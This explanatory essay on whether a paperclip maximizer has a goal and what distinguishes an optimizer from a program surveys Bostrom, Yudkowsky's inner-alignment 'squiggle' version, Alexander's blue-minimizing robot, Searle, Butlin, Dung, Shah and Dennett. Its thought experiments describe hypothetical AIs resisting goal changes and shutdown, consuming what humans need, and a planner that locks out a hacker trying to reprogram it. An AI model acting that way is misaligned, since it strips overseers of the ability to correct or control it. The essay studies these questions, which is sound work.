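# Whether a paperclip maximizer has a goal, and what makes a system an optimizer

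## The paperclip maximizer and the dispute over whether it has a goal

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence that acts so that there will be as many paperclips as possible. Since 2003, writers on the risks of AI have used it to argue that a very capable machine could destroy humanity without malice, because people, their cities and their planet are made of material that could be turned into paperclips. Most of these writers assume the machine has a goal. Some readers doubt this, pointing out that the machine runs a program and that a program can make paperclips without having a goal.

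The doubt stems from a disagreement about the word "goal-directed". People use it for behaviour aimed at an outcome, but they differ over what "aimed at" requires. The word "optimizer" raises the same problem. An optimizer is a system that optimizes, as opposed to a thing that something else optimized. A paperclip is well optimized, because designers refined its shape over many trials, but it is not an optimizer.

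### Two versions of the story

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom first mentions paperclips while listing how superintelligence would differ from earlier technology, to illustrate that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no urge to revolt. It might just as well have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. When Bostrom later discusses what could go wrong, he describes a well-meaning team of programmers who make "a big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of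 space into paperclip factories.

In Bostrom's story, nobody tells the AI to make paperclips, but in the popular retelling somebody does. The computer scientist Venkat Arun tells the popular version in *Let's make paperclips!*, where someone gives a capable AI the single objective of manufacturing paperclips, and it acquires resources, resists being switched off and eventually uses up what humans need to live. This version is a warning against careless instructions. Bostrom was making the broader point that great intelligence does not guarantee goals that a human would find sensible.

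Bostrom also pictured such a machine's goal as a component that programmers put there and that the machine uses to evaluate its options. He thought that a general superintelligence could make its own plans, so "autonomous agent" would describe it better than "tool". He argued that an agent whose top goal is X will not change that goal to Y, because doing so would make X less likely. But he restricted the argument to machines with a "definite, declarative goal-structure", and said that humans, with their competing drives, may have no top goal.

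The second version of the story has no such component. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, credits the first mention of the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, on an internet mailing list. According to the entry, many people took the lesson to be about outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI the correct goal, but Yudkowsky has since stated that he meant a failure of inner alignment. In his version, humans give the AI a goal other than making paperclips, perhaps a good one, but its internal processes settle on something that looks arbitrary from outside. It might end up valuing tiny molecular squiggles shaped roughly like paperclips, which hardly any human would think worth having.

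This version makes the question about goals harder. No programmer wrote "paperclips" anywhere, so nobody can point to a line of code that states the goal. Anyone who holds that the squiggle maximizer has a goal must explain which facts about the machine make that true. Multicore and colleagues do not address this, and use "optimization process", "goal-seeker" and "utility-function-maximizer" as three names for the same thing. The sceptics dispute that they are the same thing.

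### The exchange of December 2019

In December 2019, two commenters bluntly discussed whether a paperclip maximizer has a goal on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Their comments appeared under *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a post that ties goal-directedness to the best way of predicting a system.

The first commenter suggested that people define goals by what they care about, so a shift of perspective can make anything look goal-directed, or nothing. By this reasoning, a robot built to twitch is achieving its purpose, and so is a bottle cap that keeps a drink in its bottle. A human being, meanwhile, may just do things and afterwards make up a story about having intended them. On whether the paperclip maximizer has a goal, the commenter wrote, "Maybe not: it just makes paperclips because it's programmed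 to", and added that it has no more idea of what it is doing than the bottle cap has. The commenter concluded that goals belong to the map people draw of the world, not to the territory.

The other commenter objected that "goal-directed" had changed its meaning several times. A bottle cap achieves a purpose, which is a state of the world. People also eat, sleep and keep themselves in a certain condition, and they would go on pursuing much the same ends if their circumstances changed. The commenter added that the machine in the last example sounds like one that makes paperclips without optimizing, and so is not a maximizer, since to "opt" is to choose from a range of possibilities. The first commenter took this as confirmation that what counts as a goal shifts with which feature of a thing one finds important.

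The appeal to the word "opt" is the weakest part of the reply, since "optimize" comes from the Latin for "best", but the point doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the machine as one that takes whichever action it expects to leave the most paperclips in existence. It can meet this definition even if it has worked out the consequences of only two actions, as long as it always prefers the one from which it expects more paperclips. A machine that makes many paperclips is not a maximizer unless it chooses its actions this way.

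That settles little beyond who used the word "maximizer" correctly. The first commenter could grant that the maximizer compares actions and still object that it does so because programmers made it that way, and without knowing that it is comparing them. They would still disagree about whether comparing actions is enough for having a goal.

### A press, a regulator and a planner

Three machines much simpler than a superintelligence make the disagreement easier to handle.

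The press repeats one fixed sequence of movements that bends wire into paperclips. If the wire runs out, the press goes on bending air.

The regulator measures its output and adjusts the wire feed to hold 100 paperclips a minute. When a worn roller brings the rate down to 94, the regulator speeds up the feed until the rate is back at 100. If the rate rises to 106, it slows the feed.

The planner predicts how many paperclips each available plan would yield and carries out the plan with the highest prediction. If the wire is about to run out, the plan with the highest prediction will include ordering more, provided the planner can predict the effect of an order.

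The press bends wire because its program makes it do so, and the planner orders wire for the same reason. "Because it's programmed to" is true of all three systems, so it doesn't distinguish them. If being programmed rules out having a goal, none of the three has one. Someone who credits the planner with a goal but not the press has to find the difference in what their programs do.

Each machine has a policy, the complete rule that fixes what a system does in each situation. The press's policy is to make the next movement, whatever the situation. The regulator's policy is to speed up the feed below 100, slow it above 100 and otherwise leave it alone. The planner's policy is too long to write out in practice, because it covers every set of circumstances in which the planner might have to choose. But a policy doesn't specify how the system arrives at its response. In principle, an engineer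 could run the planner through every possible situation and record its responses in a lookup table, a list that gives one fixed response to each situation without calculating consequences. The planner and the table would then have the same policy.

Unlike the table, the planner works out its response. Its world model predicts what would follow from an action. The planner also searches, which means it considers several candidates and selects among them by their score. The rule that gives the score is an objective function. The regulator has a target number and a measurement, but it never compares possible adjustments to find which would do better.

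Search can also take place before a machine exists. Suppose an engineer tries fifty bending sequences, scores each by how many paperclips it gets from a metre of wire, and builds a press that uses the best one. The engineer used an objective function and a search, but the press contains neither, so it is optimized without being an optimizer. Sometimes the product of a search is itself an optimizer. The introductory essay *Mesa-optimization* gives the example of evolution, which produced human beings.

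### How the planner chooses

Suppose the planner has two plans for the day. Running the line at its usual speed yields 1,000 paperclips for certain. Running it at a new, higher speed has a 40% chance of yielding 3,000, and a 60% chance of jamming the line at once and yielding none. The planner weights each result by its probability and adds them up, which gives the expected value of the fast plan:

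0.4 × 3,000 + 0.6 × 0 = 1,200

Since 1,200 is more than 1,000, the planner runs the line fast. On six out of ten such days, it makes no paperclips. A maximizer chooses the plan with the highest expected value, which may not give the best result on a particular day. With these yields, the fast plan has the higher expected value whenever its chance of success is better than one in three.

In the sum, 3,000 paperclips count as exactly three times as good as 1,000 because the planner's utility function, the numerical score it gives to outcomes or to whole histories, is proportional to the number of paperclips. Yudkowsky stipulates a proportional utility function for the paperclip maximizer too, but his counts paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. A thousand paperclips that last ten years would then beat 1,500 that last five. A planner with the same world model and search but a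 different utility function can make a different choice. If it scored an outcome by the square root of the number of paperclips, the certain 1,000 would be worth about 31.6 and the gamble about 21.9 (0.4 times the square root of 3,000), so it would run the line at its usual speed.

The planner can follow this procedure without feeling anything about paperclips, but it needs some internal stand-in for them, a quantity that its predictions are about. The description "has no idea that that's what it's doing" therefore fits the planner less obviously than it fits the press. This leaves open whether such a stand-in counts as an idea, and whether a system needs an idea to have a goal.

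### Purpose, effect and goal

Much of the quarrel of 2019 comes from running together three things that can come apart.

The maker's purpose is what somebody built the machine for. The machine's effect is whatever it brings about, so the press's effects include heat, noise and scrap wire as well as paperclips. The machine's own goal, if it has one, is the outcome its behaviour is aimed at. The bottle cap has a purpose and an effect, and the first commenter counted it as goal-directed because of its purpose. For the maximizer, the standard changed to whether the machine knows what it is doing.

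The planner shows how purpose and goal could diverge. Its owner's purpose is to sell paperclips, but the engineer writes a utility function that counts every paperclip, and the planner fills the warehouse with paperclips too small to hold two sheets together. If the planner has a goal of its own, the best candidate is maximizing the number of paperclips, which nobody wanted for its own sake. Bostrom's programmers make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. In the squiggle version, purpose and goal differ even more, because the makers' purpose had nothing to do with squiggles. So we can't infer a machine's goal from its maker's intentions, or from its effects, since the press makes noise without having that as a goal.

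### Four answers

Four views compete over what would do.

One view is that a programmed machine only carries out its program, so the paperclips are its output and any goal belongs to the people who made it or watch it.

According to another view, a system has a goal if the best way to predict what it does is to treat it as choosing actions that promote some outcome.

A different answer counts a system as an optimizer if it reaches its target despite disturbance. *The ground of optimization* takes this approach, looking for a tendency to evolve towards a predictable target configuration.

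On the remaining view, a system has a goal only if its internal process compares possible actions and chooses among them. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes the intuition behind this view, that an agent which searches for the best action is goal-directed, but gives exceptions, such as an agent that picks actions beginning with the letter "A".

The last two views disagree most clearly about the regulator. It returns to 100 paperclips a minute after many kinds of interference, but it never compares anything.

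The disagreement is still open. In a mid-2026 LessWrong post, *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a user who had been reading about AI control (the study of how to keep AI systems in check even if they work against their overseers) noted that discussions of control assume a difference between a system that executes a policy and one that pursues an outcome despite constraints. The user asked whether there was an accepted threshold between the two or whether the difference depended on the observer. A commenter replied that this was "kind of an open research question" and offered a rule of thumb close to the disturbance view: a system is more optimizer-like the more reliably it converges on a target, whatever the starting conditions and obstacles. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, always tries to win. A language model that has had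 only its initial training on text will do radically different things if someone changes the opening prompt, so it ranks lower, though the commenter thought it clearly intelligent. The user found this helpful and wondered whether being an optimizer might be a matter of degree.

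## The view that a programmed machine only carries out its program

On this view, a full description of a machine's program explains everything the machine does, and saying that the machine is trying to make paperclips adds nothing. People often use the view to dismiss talk of a machine's goals in one line, as in the 2019 LessWrong exchange. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave a fuller argument for it in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011).

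### A robot that shoots at blue

Alexander imagines a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot is programmed to roll forward a set distance, sweep the camera around and average the colour values of the pixels in the image. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the place where the blue appeared and carries on. The program contains nothing else. Someone who watched the robot for an afternoon would conclude that it destroys blue objects and be tempted to call it a blue-minimizer. They might guess that it is a surgical robot burning away cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a weapon against terrorists in blue uniforms.

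Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector, which casts a hologram of a blue object five metres ahead. The robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, with no effect. It does the same on every later visit. A machine trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world would destroy the projector. In ordinary surroundings, "reduces blue" and "fires at whatever registers as blue" describe the robot equally well, but only the second description predicts what it does in this room.

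In the next case, someone fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot doesn't try to stop them, though it would shoot at them if they were wearing blue. Afterwards it doesn't correct for the lens and starts shooting yellow objects. We would expect a machine that was trying to reduce the amount of blue to protect its ability to hit blue things, or to restore it. In the hologram case the robot used a means that didn't work, but here it also fails to do either of these things.

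One could object that the robot has the goal but is too stupid to pursue it well. Alexander answers this by giving the robot human-level intelligence in a side module that has no access to the robot's source code. The module can learn about the robot only by watching what it does, and may decide, as the outside observers did, that it is on a mission against blue. Alexander then teaches it exactly how hologram projectors work. The robot's behavior doesn't change, because its program still has it scan and shoot, and nothing the module learns affects the laser. With the lens on, the intelligent robot knows that it is shooting yellow objects and keeps shooting them, though it may be horrified and wonder why it can't work up the will to destroy blue ones.

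Alexander writes, "The robot is not maximizing or minimizing anything". He calls it a behaviour-executor, a system that carries out programmed responses without pursuing any outcome. Observers could state the robot's goal more carefully, for instance as minimizing whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except in the case of holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding terms to a formula until it passes through every data point but explains nothing.

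Alexander does accept that somebody had a goal. Suppose the US Department of Homeland Security built the robot to attack blue-uniformed terrorists who had neither hologram projectors nor inverting lenses. The department wanted the terrorists dead, and its engineers wrote instructions that would achieve this in the conditions they expected. The instructions mention neither terrorists nor the amount of blue in the world. Alexander calls it "a confusion of levels" to credit the robot with the goal of minimizing blue, because that goal was the department's.

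In the comments, a reader who argued from control theory, the study of systems that hold some quantity steady, objected that "it has no goal" doesn't follow from "it runs this program", any more than it follows from the robot being made of atoms. An account of how a thing works can explain its goal without showing that it has none. The reader added that the robot can have a different goal from the department's.

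In his answer, Alexander described another robot, one that does have the goal of killing terrorists. If a hacker tried to reprogram it to make cars, it would do anything it could to stop him, because his success would leave more terrorists alive. That robot runs a program too, yet Alexander said it has a goal. His objection to the blue robot was that it has the wrong kind of program. He granted that the blue robot has goals if the word is used loosely enough, and said he would then restate his thesis as the claim that those goals are not "context-independent and reflective". So the best argument for the view supports only the narrower claim that some programs that look goal-directed aren't.

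### Taste buds and a digger wasp

Alexander's distinction has a counterpart in biology. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who held that we should think of individual organisms as executing adaptations rather than as maximizing fitness, roughly their success in leaving descendants. Yudkowsky's example is taste buds, which steered people towards sugar and fat fifty thousand years ago, when both were scarce and critical. In rich countries, calories are now so plentiful that they do harm, but taste buds haven't changed. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Tooby and Cosmides explain that this doesn't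 happen because natural selection can't tailor an individual organism's behaviour to a specific situation.

Like the blue robot, the taste bud was shaped by something outside it in a way that used to serve an end, but the mechanism doesn't contain that end. Taste buds belong to people, though, and a person who wants ice cream will drive to a shop if the freezer is empty. Humans can lack the goal of maximizing fitness and still have plenty of other goals. In the same way, the fact that minimizing blue was the department's idea doesn't show that the robot has no goal of its own. The argument that it has none rests on its program and on how it behaves with the hologram and the lens.

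Sphex, a genus of digger wasp, is the standard example of an animal that looks purposeful but follows a fixed routine. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to look again. In 1963, the engineer and science writer Dean Wooldridge reported that this had once happened forty times in a row. If the story is right, the wasp is only carrying out a routine, as a simple machine does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

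*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the story to its origin and found the evidence for it weak. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. In the same account, he described another colony of the same species whose wasps seized the cricket and dragged it straight in after it had been moved two or three times. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related species around 1900, and their wasp stopped making the extra visit after four to seven rounds. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his likely source, a popular science book of 1931, reported it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

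Later tests also gave mixed results. In a five-year study published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may also serve a purpose. Walter Teschner noticed in the 1950s that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can easily get stuck.

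This deprives the view's supporters of their favourite example from nature, but it doesn't refute their reasoning, because some systems do run fixed routines, as the press does. The wasps also show why it is risky to use Alexander's method on a system whose program you haven't read. People watched a wasp repeat a step, assumed they knew what the step was for, and concluded that the wasp was mindless.

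### Programming movements and programming a criterion

Saying that a machine is "programmed to" do something can mean that an engineer specified its movements, as with the press, or a criterion for choosing movements, as with the planner. The planner's criterion is the predicted number of paperclips, and its program also includes a way of making the predictions. The planner orders more wire when the wire runs low, but its program need not contain a rule for doing so. The program only has to list ordering wire among the planner's possible actions, and the planner chooses it when it predicts that ordering will yield more paperclips than the alternatives.

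IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, executed instructions at every step. Many of those instructions had it look ahead through possible moves and compare the resulting positions. Its programmers couldn't have beaten Kasparov themselves, so they can't simply have written down their own good moves for it to repeat. Deep Blue did only what it was programmed to do, but that description leaves out its search for good moves.

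Alexander later described animals in these terms. *Willpower, Human and Machine* revisits a passage about how evolution at first inserted behaviours directly, such as growing towards the light. It then gave more complicated animals drives, such as hunger, and they worked out for themselves how to satisfy them. Evolution gave Alexander hunger, for example, and he figured out that he could satisfy it by opening his fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution produced both the hunger and the growing towards the light, so tracing a behaviour back to whatever designed it doesn't tell us whether the behaviour was inserted directly or worked out to satisfy a drive.

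Alexander's tests give different results for the planner than for the blue robot. If the planner meets a hologram of a coil of wire and its world model counts the hologram as wire, it will send a robotic arm to fetch the coil. If an engineer then adds the facts about holograms to the world model, the predicted yield from fetching that coil falls to zero, and the planner picks another plan. The planner's knowledge affects its predictions, which determine what it does. Teaching the blue robot about holograms made no difference because the knowledge sat in a side module with no connection to the laser.

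The lens works similarly. If the planner's world model includes its own camera, and removing the lens is one of its available plans, it will remove the lens whenever it predicts that doing so will lead to more paperclips. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green and probably wouldn't bother if it were already wet enough. He uses the sprinkler because of what he expects it to do. By contrast, one of Alexander's commenters said that the blue robot's decisions don't depend on how the future depends on them.

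### Wei Dai's grid robot

The planner passes these tests only if its world model is good enough. The computer engineer Wei Dai, replying in the comments, described a robot that chooses by consequences but behaves just like Alexander's robot. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that shooting at a blue cell will turn the cell another colour. Its utility function assigns negative utility to blue cells.

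Suppose each blue cell lowers the score by one point, and the hologram appears in the grid as one blue cell. The robot predicts one blue cell and a score of −1 if it doesn't fire, and no blue cells and a score of 0 if it does. So it fires, but the hologram stays blue. Because the robot always predicts that shooting will work, it repeats this calculation on the next visit and fires again. With the lens on, yellow objects appear in the grid as blue cells, so the robot shoots them. It never evaluates removing the lens, because the grid contains only coloured cells and doesn't represent the lens or camera.

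Alexander's robot makes no comparisons, while Wei Dai's compares two futures, but nobody could tell them apart by watching them in the room with the projector. Failures with the hologram and the lens can therefore result from a poor world model as well as a missing one. We know that Alexander's robot is a behaviour-executor because he described its entire program at the start. The same failures wouldn't establish this for a machine whose program we hadn't seen.

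Wei Dai asked what such a robot "actually wants", given that the real world is not a grid of coloured cells. One commenter guessed that it wants to take whichever action leaves the fewest blue cells according to its current model, and that this probably doesn't match any coherent utility function over the real world. That seems right, but it doesn't support the view that the robot has no goal. A man's search for the fountain of youth has a goal, even though the fountain doesn't exist and it may be hard to say what would count as finding it.

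Another commenter thought it hardly mattered what the robot wants because, unlike humans, it doesn't care what it wants. The commenter added that humans, if asked, can reflect and say they would like to defer to a smarter version of themselves. Someone replied by imagining a robot that gives an equally thoughtful speech about wanting to be wiser and nicer to strangers, "and then goes right back to zapping blue".

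### Whether a goal needs awareness

That robot is part of a separate dispute. The 2019 commenter complained that the paperclip maximizer has no idea what it is doing, which could be true even of a machine that chooses actions by their consequences.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the classic argument that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He gets so good at following the rules that his written answers look like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese by running the program either. Some critics replied that the man in the room is only one part of a system,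 and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and still not know what any of the symbols meant.

This view relies on a distinction between two kinds of intentionality, which is the philosophical term for being about something. A person's thought about paperclips has original intentionality, because it is about paperclips without anyone having to interpret it. The word "paperclips" printed on a box has only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who use the word that way. A set of lecture notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, *Searle: Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, applies the distinction to a chess computer, which is probably too simple to have original intentionality and has at most what it derives from its programmers. Searle says that we talk of a door "knowing" when to open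 because our tools are "extensions of our purposes", and that nothing follows from such talk. According to the textbook section *Artefacts*, his followers conclude that machines can't have goals of their own, because our design is ultimately the reason for everything they do.

Applied to the planner, this would mean that the number it maximizes is about paperclips only because an engineer decided that it should be. That may be right, but a borrowed goal should be a goal that somebody has, and nobody wanted the warehouse full of paperclips too small to hold paper. A follower of Searle can reply that the engineer at least wrote a formula that counts paperclips, and that the planner borrows its goal from the formula. This reply doesn't work for the squiggle maximizer, whose makers never wrote anything about squiggles. The follower would have to say that it doesn't have even a borrowed goal while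 it rearranges the planet into squiggles. The Chinese room argument is also about understanding a language, so it needs a further premise to show that a system that doesn't understand isn't aiming at anything.

Philosophers who write about artificial agents mostly reject that premise. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions. Pacherie (2026) writes in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to model agency on intentional human action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency.

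In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), the philosopher Patrick Butlin assumes that agency takes a range of forms. A reinforcement learning system gets numerical rewards for what it does and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them over time. Butlin argues that these systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Some also use a model of their environment to search through what might happen next, and he writes that what they do "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

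In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) holds that an agent need not be aware, but must have learned to act as it does through a process sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how an action now makes rewards available later. A program that learns to play Atari games from the score meets this condition. An image classifier does not, because its answers have no effect on which picture it sees next. Nor does a robot whose programmer wrote in the route through one particular maze, since it never learned that the turns lead to the exit. Butlin also excludes a system that plans with a model supplied by its programmer, because "Planners have little autonomy".

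This is the strongest form of the complaint that a machine is merely programmed. If an engineer told the planner that an order brings wire and that wire becomes paperclips, the planner is relying on the engineer's discoveries. But the view has an odd consequence for two planners with the same program and world model, if one learned the model by trial and error and the other received a copy. They will do the same calculations and choose the same plans, yet only the first will count as an agent. Butlin accepts that agency depends on history. He argues that theories based only on a system's reasoning in the moment can't distinguish the image classifier from the Atari player, since neither reasons much before it responds. That may be a good reason to count learning in favour of agency, but it is a weaker reason to exclude a planner that was given its model, since that planner reasons a great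 deal before it acts.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung gives a more graded account, scoring systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). Even a bacterium has some goal-directedness, because it reliably avoids noxious stimuli, while a pocket calculator has none, because it doesn't keep seeking out any state. A system is highly goal-directed if, like the planner, it works out the expected value of possible actions from what they would lead to and how valuable that would be, and selects the best.

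Dung thinks Butlin's forward-searching systems have shown only this high degree of goal-directedness, and that acting for reasons usually takes more. A system would act for reasons if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, though Dung leaves open whether a simpler system could too. The planner has no such ability, so it would score high on goal-directedness and apparently zero on intentionality.

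Dung deliberately defines his five dimensions of agency so that none of them presupposes consciousness, meaning subjective experience. Consciousness is hard to investigate, and if agency depended on it, every claim about agency would be equally contestable. He also wants the concept of agency to explain things on its own. Dung acknowledges that these are arguments about what makes a concept useful, and they won't persuade someone who is sure that a goal has to involve a felt desire.

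With its side module switched on, Alexander's robot has a very clear idea of an outcome. It believes in its mission against blue, understands holograms and is ashamed of shooting yellow things, but none of this affects the laser. The planner may experience nothing at all, but if its prediction of the number of paperclips changes, its plan can change too. That makes the planner the better candidate for a machine whose behaviour is aimed at an outcome, so awareness of an outcome is not enough for a goal. Awareness might still be necessary, in addition to a representation that guides action. But then it should explain something about the behaviour that the representation doesn't, and it is hard to see what that would be in the planner's case. People who insist on awareness may instead be asking whether anything matters to the machine, which is a fair but separate question.

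### What the view implies for the three machines

In its general form, the view implies that none of the three machines has a goal, since all three run programs. The same conclusion follows if having a goal requires awareness and none of the machines is conscious.

Alexander's narrower version distinguishes between them. The press is a behaviour-executor and has no goal. The regulator probably has none either, because Alexander read the blue robot as a simple link from stimulus to response, and the regulator's rule, "below 100, speed up the feed", looks like another. If someone resets the target to 50 paperclips a minute, the regulator will hold production at 50 and do nothing to restore the old target.

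The planner can meet Alexander's standard. If its world model covers the effects of being reprogrammed, and its available plans include locking the control room, it will lock out a hacker who wants to reprogram it to make staples, because it predicts that doing so will lead to more paperclips. A planner with a cruder world model would let the hacker in, as Wei Dai's robot would. It would then fail Alexander's test, even though it was still choosing, from the plans it could consider, the one it predicted would lead to the most paperclips.

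## The view that a goal is a way of predicting a machine

On this view, a machine has a goal if the best way to predict its behaviour is to suppose that it pursues one. The goal doesn't have to appear in the program, and the maker need not have intended it. The view depends on what counts as "best", because an observer who may pick any goal can find one that fits any behaviour.

### A utility function for every machine

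Suppose a random number generator drives a robot's motors, and all the robot does is twitch left or right once a second. Over three seconds it has eight possible histories, and it happens to twitch left, then right, then left. An observer then writes a utility function that scores left-right-left as 1 and the other seven histories as 0. The robot has maximized this function. If it had twitched right three times, the observer could have scored that history 1 instead.

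This works for the press too. Suppose the wire runs out at noon and the press keeps running without it until evening. The observer scores that exact day 1 and every other day 0, including a day on which more wire arrives and the press makes twice as many paperclips. By this score, running without wire all afternoon was the best thing the press could have done.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the general recipe, and the example of the twitching robot, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy, and let h stand for everything that has happened so far and a for the next action:

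U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

A machine with that policy scores 1 at every step, and a machine with any other policy scores less. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out that a wrong action might raise the machine's total score if it kept the machine running longer, and suggested that the function give 0 at every step from the first wrong action onward.

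### What coherence arguments show

Shah used the recipe against a popular line of reasoning about superintelligence, which starts from coherence arguments. These arguments show that people whose choices break certain rules do worse by their own standards. Suppose a collector prefers steel paperclips to brass, plastic to steel, and brass to plastic, and will pay a penny for each swap she likes. She starts with a brass paperclip and pays a penny for a steel one, another for a plastic one and a third to get back to brass, so she ends up where she started but three pence poorer. Her strategy is called dominated, because some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. The best-known theorem in this area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, covers choices between gambles. They proved that if someone's choices obey a few axioms, those choices maximize the expected value of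 some utility function.

A superintelligence would presumably notice any losing pattern that humans could spot in its choices, and fix it if that was worth the trouble. So it should look to us like a maximizer of expected utility. Many people think such maximizers are dangerous, and conclude that a superintelligence would be dangerous too.

Shah accepts that a superintelligence would look like a maximizer, but points out that the twitching robot does too. Nobody can exploit the robot the way a trader could exploit the collector, because the robot has no obvious preferences to use against it. Yet it isn't aiming at anything, not even at twitching. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would guard its battery and might be a threat. This one will eventually break down and lie still, and the utility function that fits its behaviour will assign a 1 to the history that includes the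 breakdown. Since every kind of behaviour maximizes some utility function, and some behaviour isn't goal-directed, we can't infer that a machine has a goal just because it can be modelled as a maximizer.

Shah argues that the twitching robot could be intelligent if it predicted the world very accurately but its predictions had no effect on its movements, like Alexander's blue robot with its side module. Shah wholeheartedly agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but says this objection relies on facts about the people who build machines. Katja Grace later answered, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that coherence still pushes systems towards having goals.

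Shah's recipe works because it scores whole histories, so no two situations count as the same. If the utility function depends only on the number of paperclips in the warehouse at the end of the day, a machine can fail to maximize it. For example, a machine fails if it swaps its wire around in a circle, loses a metre at each swap, and has less to bend into paperclips by evening. A reviewer of Shah's post objected on these grounds that coherence theorems have real content wherever resources are limited, even for a bacterium swimming in search of food. Shah agreed that they do once someone has specified what counts as a resource and an outcome, but said he was criticizing the abstract argument, which specifies neither.

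An observer must already know what the press did to write its trivial function, so the function can't help anyone predict what the press will do next. Ronny Fernandez, whose 2019 post started the exchange about whether a paperclip maximizer has a goal, compared the function to the theory that "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it". He and others therefore ask whether supposing that a machine has a goal helps predict what it will do.

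### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett had worked on this idea for decades. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) is about systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. There he called this way of predicting the intentional stance and contrasted it with two others. In the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we predict it from what somebody designed the thing to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside.

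We take the intentional stance towards the planner by first treating it as rational. We work out what it should believe given what it can measure, for instance that the wire will last another hour, and we attribute to it a desire for paperclips. We then predict that it will do what a rational agent with that belief and desire would do, which is order wire. We can make this prediction without reading its code. If it makes mistakes, we lower our estimate of its rationality until our predictions are correct.

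Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that describing a machine by its goal is more than a convenient fiction, because some descriptions of this kind are better than others, and which ones are better doesn't depend on our taste. He starts with pictures of black and white bars that contain varying amounts of random noise. Suppose such a picture has 1,000 dots. Listing them one by one takes 1,000 bits, one for each dot. If only ten dots are out of place, it takes far fewer bits to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Picking out one dot in a thousand takes about ten bits, so ten exceptions take about 100. If half the dots are out of place, the list of exceptions alone takes about 5,000 bits, so mentioning the bars doesn't make the description shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought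 of it.

He applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, somebody could lay out a vast pattern of cells that works as a computer and plays chess. An observer who knows the rule can work out the state of every cell without error, but finding the next move this way takes an enormous amount of calculation. Someone who recognises that the pattern is playing chess can predict the move in moments by looking for a good one, with some risk of error. The first observer could easily miss that the grid is playing chess at all, even while describing every cell correctly.

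Dennett allows that two descriptions of a person's beliefs may do equally well, one much shorter and the other more accurate, and he thinks there may be no further fact about which gives the person's true beliefs. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons 2019) develops the analogy into the thesis that a report of a belief describes it without specifying its exact content. "The planner wants paperclips" would then be a useful summary that leaves a good deal out. So on Dennett's view, some claims about goals are plainly wrong, such as that the twitching robot wants to twitch left at noon, but there may not be a single right answer in every case.

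### The shortest program that predicts the machine

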